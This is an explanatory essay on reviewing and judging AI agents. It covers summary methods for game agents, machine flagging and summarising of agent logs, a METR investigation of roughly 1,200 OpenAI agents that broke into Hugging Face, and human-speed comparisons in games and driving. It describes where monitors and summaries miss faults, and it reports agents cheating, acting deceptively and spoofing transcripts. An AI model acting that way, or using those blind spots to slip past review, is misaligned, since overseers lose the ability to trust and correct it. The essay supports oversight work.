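Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a method that uses the agent's own estimates, and many later methods build on it. It works for agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards, such as points in a game. Many of these agents calculate a number *Q*(*s*,*a*), their estimate of the total future reward if they take action *a* in situation *s* and then carry on as usual. The importance of a situation is

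*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*,*a*) − min *Q*(*s*,*a*),

the gap between the best and worst available actions. The researchers tested the method on agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase. If the agent expects 900 more points from turning left and 100 from turning right into a ghost, the importance is 800. In an empty corridor, where it expects 900 points one way and 880 the other, the importance is only 20.

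The software then builds a summary in these steps:

1. It runs the agent through 50 simulated games and calculates the importance of every situation.
2. It keeps a list of the most important moments so far, with room for five.
3. When the list is full and a new moment scores higher than the lowest one on it, the new moment takes that one's place. The software then ignores the next 50 steps, so that clips don't overlap.
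4. For each moment on the list, it saves a clip of 40 steps that ends ten steps after the moment itself.

Forty people compared three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored about 2,300, 2,700 and 3,800 points on average. They watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the score, and chose which one should play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, an increase of that size would take someone from choosing correctly 70% of the time to 85%.

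The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play. These clips from the start were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. An overseer who only has time to watch the first few minutes of a recording could be misled in the same way.

People's confidence poorly reflected their accuracy. When they compared the middle agent with the best one, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

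### Moments the agent wrongly thinks unimportant

HIGHLIGHTS can hide an agent's worst mistakes because it calculates importance from the agent's own reward estimates. Suppose an automated car fails to detect a cyclist in dark clothing. Its estimated reward is 95 for continuing and 94 for braking. The importance score is the difference, 1, so HIGHLIGHTS leaves the moment out of the summary. When the same car detects a truck, its estimated reward is 95 for braking and −1,000 for a collision, so the moment scores 1,095. Reviewers would repeatedly see the car brake for trucks and reasonably conclude that it was careful.

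Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognize the situations people care about, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. That would help with the cyclist only if another agent had detected them.

The score also depends on how many actions are available. A car can nearly always steer into a wall, so the gap in value between its best and worst actions is large almost everywhere, even on an empty road. Some later studies therefore used the gap between the best and second-best actions. But if a car can avoid a crash equally well by braking or by changing lanes, those two actions have nearly the same value, so a dangerous moment gets a low score.

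### Clips that differ, and clips of ordinary behavior

The five most important moments may all look alike, for example five narrow escapes from a ghost. Amir and Amir tried a variant that compares each new moment with the most similar one already on the list, and replaces that one if the new moment is more important. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds of telling the two weakest agents apart were about four times as high with this variant as with the original method. The variant made no significant difference for the other two pairs, which were easier to tell apart.

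Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, used criteria besides importance to choose moments. Their software looked for common and rare situations, moments when the agent was certain or uncertain what to do, and high and low points in its expected reward. They tested 11 kinds of summary with the game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river by jumping onto logs. The analysis covered 77 people, who each saw six kinds of summary for three agents.

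Showing only good moments or only bad ones gave people a false impression. Clips of low points made the best agent look worse than it was. A mixture of common and rare situations often worked better. The researchers scored how much viewers' answers differed from the agent's actual record, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement. When viewers said where one cautious agent needed practice, their answers scored 0.75 after they saw only rare situations, 0.16 after only common ones, and 0.04 after a mixture.

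A summary with one clip of every kind left people the least confident and often wrong, possibly because they couldn't see how the clips fitted together. More variety wasn't always better, and no single method worked for every agent.

None of the summaries made the third agent's problem clear. The researchers had penalized drowning so heavily that the agent never tried to cross the river. It didn't drown once in 2,000 test games, and cars killed it instead. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, although its main problem was the river. Clips can't show an agent failing at something it never attempts, so a count of how often each agent entered each part of the screen would have helped more.

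### Moments when two agents disagree

Companies often need to compare two agents, such as the current version of a driving program and an update. Summarizing each agent separately is poorly suited to this because the summaries of two good agents may show the same important moments handled in the same way. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, instead looked for moments when two agents would act differently.

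Their software lets one agent play and asks the other what it would do at each step. When the answers differ, the software lets the second agent act on its choice for a few steps, saves the result, and then restores the original situation. The importance of the disagreement is

|*V*(*s*₁) − *V*(*s*₂)|,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the situations the two agents end up in, and *V* adds together both agents' estimates of how good a situation is. If one car passes a truck on the left and the other on the right, but both soon reach the same spot, the score is close to zero. The software then swaps the agents' roles and repeats the process, because the agent in the lead determines which situations arise.

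In an experiment with 74 people and three competent Frogger agents, viewers of these clips picked the stronger agent significantly more often than viewers of HIGHLIGHTS clips in all three comparisons. Many HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive. The researchers suspect that this impression came from just one of the five clips, in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs.

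In a second experiment, 45 people judged which of two driving agents gave more weight to factors such as speed or distance from other cars. They did better with the disagreement clips in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Participants had no clear preference between the methods.

Overseers can find out what an update changed with little effort by reviewing moments where the old and new versions disagree. This method misses mistakes that both versions make. If neither version of a self-driving car detects a cyclist, for example, the two agree and the overseer gets no clip to review.

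### When choosing better clips isn't enough

Showing people HIGHLIGHTS clips instead of random ones doesn't always help them understand an agent. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out what different agents valued, such as speed or staying in the right lane. HIGHLIGHTS clips led to more correct answers than random clips in Pac-Man (159 participants) but made no significant difference in highway driving (127 participants).

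Charts that split the agent's expected reward into parts helped in both. They suited the task unusually well because they showed almost exactly what people had to work out. But there is similar evidence from a search for a fault. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants watched the same behavior from a game agent, and some also saw the agent's rewards. Only eight participants pointed out a subtle bug, and all eight had seen the rewards.

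Viewers of clips also have to work out any pattern themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model describe the pattern in words. Software recorded 50 attempts by each agent at a simple task, such as finding a key and unlocking a door, and turned every observation and action into a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo, a model far weaker than today's, then summarized these sentences.

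Six graduate students who worked on this kind of agent checked the summaries by watching about two minutes of an agent's behavior and writing down what they noticed. With partial matches counted as half, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the summaries' points. All the students who checked one agent rejected a claim that it frequently looked for walls in its path. Two minutes of video is enough to recognize an agent's usual strategy, but not to check whether a summary leaves out rare failures.

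The researchers also compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study of 192 people. About three-quarters preferred the text, and they rated it higher for clarity, completeness and accuracy. But when they had to match a summary to one of three short videos, people with text did not do significantly better than people with video. For one agent, text made them more confident without making them significantly more accurate. A company that chose a review method by asking its reviewers which one they liked could easily pick one that was no more informative than the alternative.

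### Asking questions about a replay

A fixed summary can't answer follow-up questions. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who work with an AI agent in Minecraft. The tool is based on the after-action review, a military practice in which a team goes back over a mission and traces each error to perception, decision-making or execution.

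The tool plays synchronized videos from the person's and the agent's points of view side by side. Marks on the timeline show when the agent made a decision, so the reviewer can jump to those moments. A chat window lets the reviewer ask GPT-4 about whatever is on the screen. For example, if the agent keeps chopping wood when the team already has enough, the reviewer can ask which stage of its plan it was following.

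The language model answers from a log of events, a description of the mission and the current time in the replay. It has no access to the video, so its answers about anything the log omits may be guesses. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar tool for robots gave clear but not consistently accurate explanations. They propose a user study of their own tool but report no results. In such a study, researchers could secretly add errors to the agent's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people identify the right cause.

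### Searching an agent's plans for flaws

Some agents plan ahead, so reviewers have more to examine than the agents' actions. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that played a strategy game built on StarCraft II. Before each move, the agent predicted the results of different combinations of its own and its opponent's actions. It considered 20 of its own actions and 10 replies, then 5 actions and 3 replies for the following turn. One decision could therefore involve 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 predicted outcomes, and a game could last 40 decisions.

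Five people who had helped build the agent or the software searched these predictions for about four hours, using 13 games that the agent had lost. They focused on moments just before the agent's estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, since it might have just made a mistake, and on moments when its estimates varied sharply from one possible action to the next.

Several of the agent's predictions broke the rules of the game. The agent expected a damaged base to regain health, which is impossible. It also expected enemy soldiers of a type that the enemy had no building to produce. In one case it predicted that its base would be destroyed, which would end the game, and then estimated its chance of winning on the next turn.

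These flaws were easy to describe, so the team could write a script to look for more. The script checked every prediction in six lost games and found the impossible rise in health shortly before the end of four of them. If people spend a few hours finding and understanding just one example of a flaw, they can write a test that software applies to the whole record.

The study had no comparison group and doesn't show that the flaws caused the losses. Nobody knows how many flaws the team missed. The search relied partly on the agent's own estimates, which may not drop after a mistake the agent fails to detect. Choosing lost games reduced that problem, because losses are recorded regardless of the agent's estimates. For the same reason, overseers of other agents could start from crashes, customer complaints or financial losses.

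### Reading the logs of software agents

Agents built on language models usually don't calculate an expected reward for each possible action, so HIGHLIGHTS doesn't apply to them directly. They do leave a readable record, including their commands, messages and often their written reasoning, but its length makes it difficult to review.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English nonfiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a person would need more than three and a half hours to read what each agent in Anthropic's Fermat run wrote in an hour, at 19 tokens a second or about 855 words a minute.

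An agent that runs day and night at this rate writes about 1.2 million words a day. A person reading for eight hours without a break gets through about 114,000, so reading everything would take 11 full-time readers for each agent. A thousand agents would need about 11,000. These figures are optimistic, since code and error messages probably take longer to understand than ordinary prose.

Random sampling leaves much uncertainty here too. Suppose one reader spends a whole day on 228 random 500-word passages from the log and finds no fault. By the rule of three, up to 1.3% of passages could still be faulty, or about 30 of the roughly 2,460 that one agent writes in a day.

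### Flags and machine summaries

Companies therefore use software to read the logs and send people only a summary or the most suspicious passages. A person can catch a fault only if it gets through both steps:

*P*(caught) = *P*(flagged) × *P*(person judges it correctly, given that it was flagged).

If the software flags 90% of faults and the person correctly judges 70% of those, together they catch 63%. A perfect reviewer would raise this to 90%, while perfect flagging would raise it only to 70%. In this example the company should improve human review first, perhaps by giving reviewers more time or showing them more of the surrounding log. If the software flagged only 30% of faults, even a perfect reviewer would never see the other 70%.

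The human step is easier to measure, because a company can plant faults among the flagged passages. The flagging step is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many faults the software missed. People can estimate that number by reading a random sample of unflagged passages, but a small sample catches few of the missed faults. If people read 1% of the unflagged passages and judge faults equally well there, the share caught rises only from 63% to 63.07%.

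Summaries can weaken both steps. The reviewer never learns of a fault that the summary omits, and may not investigate one that it describes too mildly. Long records can require several layers of summary, with software summarizing each agent's work and then summarizing those summaries. If each of three layers keeps 95% of the faults it receives, the final summary includes only about 86% of the original faults.

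Machine review can find real problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that AI review of the written reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5 detected many cases of cheating. But a count of detected cases doesn't show how many the software missed.

### How METR read the record of 1,200 agents

In 2026 METR had to make sense of a much larger record, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a short summary published under the same title, the contractor, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), puts the number of agents at about 1,200 from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI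 had defined for the incident.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If the average message was 100 words long, reading them all would take one person about 490 hours. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours, enough to read less than a third of the messages even if they skipped the agents' separate work.

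The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident, and METR estimated the cost at about $400,000 at normal prices. The AI reviewers tended to be sympathetic to the agents. In one case, a reviewer failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. A second AI reviewer, which METR used to check the first, suggested that the first had made the behavior sound too concerning. METR saw no sign that either was lying. But because the reviewers were similar models, the second was unlikely to catch an error that both were inclined to make.

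The choice of passages also affected what the investigators could conclude. They were more likely to read an agent's reasoning when it had just made a large advance. The agents often seemed excited, but that is to be expected in a sample made up mostly of breakthroughs. The investigators didn't examine the ends of runs, so they can't tell from this sample how the agents behaved when they were running out of time or money.

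According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Careful reading and good summaries can't correct for a false transcript on their own, so investigators have to compare the transcript with records that the agent couldn't change, such as network logs kept on a separate computer.

People can check machine summaries by comparing a random sample with the original transcripts. Suppose there are 1,200 agents with one summary each, and reviewers check 60 summaries and find none misleading. By the rule of three, up to 5% of all the summaries, or about 60, could still be misleading. To save time, reviewers could concentrate on agents that had access to passwords or other people's computers, where a misleading summary would matter most. But they should still choose some of the summaries they check at random, in case agents that seemed harmless did something harmful.

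## Comparing fast agents with a human-speed standard in games and driving

Knowing exactly what an agent did isn't enough to judge whether it did well. Comparing the agent with a person can help, but an agent that reacts many times faster may win a game or avoid a crash through speed alone. Game researchers have therefore slowed their agents to roughly human speed and checked whether they still win. Slower reactions would make a car more dangerous, so engineers leave its reaction speed alone and compare its behavior with a reference model, which is an explicit model of how a competent person would have acted in its place.

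### Action caps and reaction delays

In April 2019 OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport, Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, and took 217 milliseconds on average to react to an event. They compare this with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, because reliable figures for Dota professionals are hard to find.

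That comparison understates the agent's advantage. The 250-millisecond figure is for simple reactions, and players take longer when they also have to choose a response. OpenAI Five's reaction time didn't vary with the situation. The agent also received all the information available to its team at every step, whereas human players have to click on different parts of the map to see them. Berner and colleagues didn't think these differences biased the comparison much.

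DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals in December 2018. After complaints about its speed, DeepMind put a more restricted version on the game's public server. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the new limits. The agent could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, and it needed about 110 milliseconds to turn what it saw into an action. It also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later.

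If AlphaStar had looked at the game exactly every 370 milliseconds, it would have seen an unexpected event 185 milliseconds after it happened, on average, and responded 110 milliseconds later, for a total delay of 295 milliseconds. The real gaps between looks varied and could last several seconds, so the true average delay was longer.

DeepMind also trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. In a follow-up experiment, the agents saw everything 267 milliseconds late (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*).

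| Agent | Reaction | Limit on actions | Remaining differences from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 217 ms on average | One per hero every 133 ms | Saw all available information at once |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | 350 ms on average | Looser than in 2019 | Saw the whole visible map without moving a camera |
| AlphaStar, 2019 online games | 110 ms plus the wait for its next look | 22 non-duplicate actions per 5 seconds | Could select units anywhere on the map |
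| Capture-the-flag agents, 2019 | 267 ms delay before seeing anything | About 15 a second | Saw a coarser picture than people did |

### The dispute over AlphaStar's speed

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the agent's average in the December matches as 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and 678 for Dario "TLO" Wünsch. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. Many players disagreed. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

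Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at what the players were doing when they acted fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, and its highest rate over any five seconds was 495 a minute to his 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and a building without giving them any orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle, where nearly every action moved a unit or chose a target.

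Korzekwa also examined 15 games between professionals. Outside combat, the players often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute, partly by holding down a key that repeats the same command. In combat they mostly peaked at 200 to 350, and he found no clear case above about 450 after discounting repeated clicks and commands unrelated to the fighting. AlphaStar six times averaged more than 500 for over five seconds of combat. These figures are rough, because Korzekwa himself decided which moments counted as combat and his software could misplace events by a few seconds.

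An average can hide such a difference. In an invented example, two players each take 240 actions in a minute that includes a ten-second battle. Player A takes four actions a second throughout, and half of them repeat an earlier command. Player B takes two a second outside the battle and 14 a second during it, with no repeats.

| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions a minute | 240 | 240 |
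| Highest five-second rate, per minute | 240 | 840 |
| Actions during the battle | 40 | 140 |
| Useful actions during the battle | 20 | 140 |

B gets seven times as much done in the battle. A cap of 240 actions a minute would affect neither player, while AlphaStar's later cap would not affect A but would limit B to 44 actions in the battle. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, so the later cap alone would still let an agent use all 22 of its actions for a five-second period in the first second, then wait for four. A designer could prevent this by adding a cap on actions per second.

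The comparison also depends on how actions are counted. AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions every five seconds, or 264 a minute, but StarCraft's own counter, which counts actions differently from the cap, recorded peaks of 621 to 1,192 a minute, depending on which of the game's three races it played. Human players peaked at 890 to 4,199 by the same counter.

A former semi-professional player, commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argued that the whole debate about clicking was misguided. Professionals can press keys fast enough to control units one by one, but they can't decide fast enough what each unit should do. In the player's view, quick decisions are most of what separates a professional from an amateur, so slowing AlphaStar's actions removes part of the skill the game is supposed to test. Critics could answer that they already knew computers were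 fast and wanted to learn whether AlphaStar could plan.

The version of AlphaStar with a capped action rate ranked above 99.8% of players on the European server, so it didn't need the bursts of speed seen in December 2018 to beat nearly everyone. When Vinyals and colleagues varied the cap in smaller training runs, both a much lower cap and a higher one made the agent weaker. They suggest that the faster agent spent its training perfecting small maneuvers instead of learning varied strategies. TLO, who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, wrote that the restricted AlphaStar didn't feel superhuman. Korzekwa noticed that opponents who seemed to be AlphaStar made mistakes that skilled people almost never make, such as trapping themselves in their own base with buildings.

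### Matching reaction time and accuracy

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues measured how much of their agents' success at capture the flag came from speed. In this game, two teams try to take each other's flag, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their starting point. The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. The agents hit with 80% of their attempts and people with 48%.

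The researchers then reduced the agents' accuracy and slowed their responses, without retraining them, and had them play against a scripted opponent. With accuracy similar to a person's, the agents won less often than before but still more often than people did. Slowing their average response to 375 milliseconds did not change how often they won, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85% of their games.

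An agent might do badly in such a test because it had never practiced with the handicap. In the follow-up, the researchers trained agents with the 267-millisecond delay from the start. If the delay added to the original 258 milliseconds, these agents would have needed about 525 milliseconds to respond to an opponent, close to the human figure. Strong human players won only 21% of their games against them. The delayed agents and the humans made similar numbers of tags, but the agents captured and recovered more flags, so their success came largely from something other than fast shooting.

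The contest was still unequal in some ways after the handicaps. People saw a sharper picture and could aim more finely, which may be why 17% of their tags were at long range, compared with 0.5% of the agents'. People could also plan against the original agents. Two professional game testers practiced for six hours on a single map, drew the agents' preferred routes, and learned to win consistently by avoiding them. The testers won only 25% of games when the map changed every game.

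The main limitation for an overseer is that a slowed agent may learn to behave differently, for example by predicting more, taking fewer risks or avoiding close fights. The slow version can show whether an agent has skill beyond its speed, but an overseer has to examine the fast version to know whether it behaves acceptably.

### Robots that race and play table tennis

Slowing a physical robot is harder, because a racing drone might crash if it saw everything a quarter of a second late. In 2023, researchers in Zurich reported that their drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Swift responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. The researchers disclosed this advantage but did not remove it. The pilots also had an advantage, because their cameras sent four times as many images per second.

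In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former world champions at a race in Abu Dhabi. Its single forward-facing camera gave it a view much like a human pilot's, but did not make their response speeds any more comparable.

Slow hardware can cancel out the advantage of fast software. Google DeepMind's table tennis robot won 13 of 29 matches against people in 2024 but struggled with fast balls, partly because of delays in its own system. Sony AI's robot Ace, which the company described in 2026, reacted much faster than its opponents and won three of five matches against elite players. Its developers said they wanted it to win by playing well, not by hitting the ball faster than any person could. Limiting the power of its shots is sensible, but it doesn't show how well Ace would play if it reacted only as fast as a person.

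### Model drivers

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a lane. According to the copy published by Lexploria, the car must minimize risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could, unless the regulation sets a more specific test. One way to apply this is to simulate a dangerous situation twice, once with the automated car and once with a model of such a driver. If the modeled driver avoids the crash, the automated car should too.

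The regulation's careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize a danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), deceleration then increases by 12.65 m/s² each second until it reaches 7.59 m/s², so full braking takes another 0.6 seconds. The driver does nothing before recognizing the danger and brakes as hard as possible afterwards.

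Real drivers often ease off earlier. The Fuzzy Safety Model, also in the regulation, allows for this by braking gently when a situation is only somewhat risky. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the model's settings as a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 meters per second squared and maximum braking of 6 meters per second squared.

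Both models only approximate how people drive. When researchers ran them on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in, one generally braked later than the human drivers had. If the standard brakes too late, some crashes that ordinary people would have avoided will count as unavoidable.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), this driver's response time increases linearly with the "ramp-up time", which is how long a situation takes to become clearly dangerous. A child who runs into the road creates a short ramp-up and a fast response, while a car ahead that slows gradually creates a long ramp-up and a slower response. Waymo based this relationship on people who were looking at the road when a conflict began.

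### Stopping distance

The benefit of a faster reaction follows from a short calculation. During a delay of *t* seconds, a car traveling at speed *v* covers *vt*. If it then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The total is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Take braking of 7 meters per second squared, a human delay of 1.15 seconds (the careful driver's 0.4 plus 0.75) and an assumed machine delay of 0.2 seconds:

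| Speed | Human stops in | Machine stops in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14.5 m | 6.6 m | 7.9 m |
| 60 km/h | 39.0 m | 23.2 m | 15.8 m |
| 120 km/h | 117.7 m | 86.0 m | 31.7 m |

The faster reaction cuts the stopping distance by more than half at 30 km/h but only by about a quarter at 120 km/h, because braking takes up most of the distance at high speed. A person would have to drive at about 42 km/h to stop in the same distance as the machine does at 60 km/h. Brakes that take 0.6 seconds to reach full force add almost 0.3 seconds of travel for both the person and the machine.

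Dividing the distance by *v* gives the shortest sufficient warning time, *t* + *v*/(2*a*). When another car cuts in, *v* is the speed at which the two cars are closing. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* represents Regulation 157's separate requirement for this case with a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 meters per second squared. If the other car is 20 km/h slower, the automated car must avoid a crash whenever it has more than about 0.8 seconds of warning.

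No driver could avoid some crashes. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests AI driving systems by inserting obstacles into recorded scenes. When the obstacle appeared half a second ahead, braking at up to 8 meters per second squared could not prevent the collision in 22% of cases in one collection of scenes and 28% in another. Even with no reaction delay, a car braking that hard can stop for a stationary obstacle half a second ahead only if it is traveling slower than 8 meters per second (29 km/h).

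### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimated, using a model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

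The stopping-distance formula can convert these speeds into a difference in braking time. If both drivers braked at 7 meters per second squared, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph would take 3.6 meters, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph would take 1.3 meters. The model driver therefore began to brake about 2.3 meters later, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph, which is a believable difference between a computer and an attentive person.

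The result also doesn't depend much on the person's exact reaction time. They would have hit the girl at about 12 mph if they had reacted a tenth of a second sooner, and at about 16 mph if they had reacted a tenth of a second later. Based on these numbers, Waymo's claim that its car braked better than a person would have is plausible.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days after the collision. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines the broader question of whether the car was appropriately cautious, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around. The agency planned to look at how the system is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to the speed limit.

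According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026), five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause.

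Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably above the 15-mph limit moments before the collision. At a steady 17 mph, it would have left the school zone only about 1.6 seconds before reaching the point of impact. But the NTSB's account doesn't give the car's speed inside the zone, and the car could have sped up from 15 to 17 mph after leaving it, which takes less than a second at an ordinary rate of acceleration.

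Those 2 mph could have made a large difference. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, and 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car traveling at √253, or just under 16 mph. At 15 mph the car would have stopped about 40 centimeters short of the girl, provided she had run the same way. It would have stopped short whatever the braking force, as long as the force was the same in both cases.

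A car can brake better than an attentive person and still be going too fast for its surroundings. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, who replied that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. That is a good reason to prefer the car to a typical speeding driver, but it doesn't show that the car was as cautious as a careful driver would have been.

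Other failures don't involve reaction time. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that federal agencies were already investigating Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, that had driven past school buses or failed to stop fully while children were getting on or off. A model of emergency braking can't test for this failure, because a driver who stops for the bus avoids the kind of emergency the model covers.

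### Who sets the standard, and when the clock starts

Waymo built both the car and the model of a human driver that it used to defend the car's safety. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the company's models of how people avoid collisions as proprietary. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* acknowledges that Waymo can make its test easier or harder by changing the model's response time, which is similar to choosing a faster or slower group of human drivers.

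One reply is that Waymo's model driver is a hard standard for an automated car to beat because, unlike real drivers, it never looks at a phone. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a newer kind of model with people's responses in two emergencies. In one of them, about 10% of the people crashed without any noticeable reaction, possibly because they were distracted, and the model had no equivalent of this.

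In June, Waymo (2026) also announced that *Nature Communications* had published a new reference model that it developed with Delft University of Technology. Outsiders can now check the model's equations and compare them with human data. To apply the model, someone still has to decide when the danger began in each case and how quickly it became clear, and a company defending its own car has an interest in the answer. Investigators could reduce that problem by making those decisions themselves before they see how the car performed.

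The result of comparing an automated car with a human driver can depend on when the test scenario starts. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticizes a proposed European rule that required a car to avoid a vehicle cutting in only once that vehicle was 30 centimeters into the car's lane. A vehicle drifting sideways at 0.6 meters a second takes half a second to move that far, and an attentive driver might already be slowing down by then. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) notes that Regulation 157 starts its test scenarios when the lane change begins, and cites researchers who start theirs five seconds before the sideways movement. An earlier start gives both drivers a chance to avoid the emergency.

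Defenders of braking tests can answer that the tests were never meant to cover everything. Waymo combines its collision tests with other methods before deciding its system is ready. Regulation 157 also requires a safe following distance, which makes emergencies less likely. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 26.7 meters behind the vehicle ahead. The machine in the table could stop within that distance even if the vehicle ahead stopped instantly, while the human would need 39 meters.

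Judging the car's speed on the school street requires an equivalent rule. The Fuzzy Safety Model wouldn't supply one, because its test for vehicles cutting in applies braking only if the other vehicle is moving toward the car's path, and the vehicles in Santa Monica were waiting in line. Investigators could instead run one comparison from when the girl became visible, to test the car's braking, and another from when the car turned onto the street with school traffic already in view, to test whether it should have been going slower. For the second comparison, they would need to know how fast careful drivers pass a line of waiting cars outside a school, which they could measure on the same street at the same time of day.
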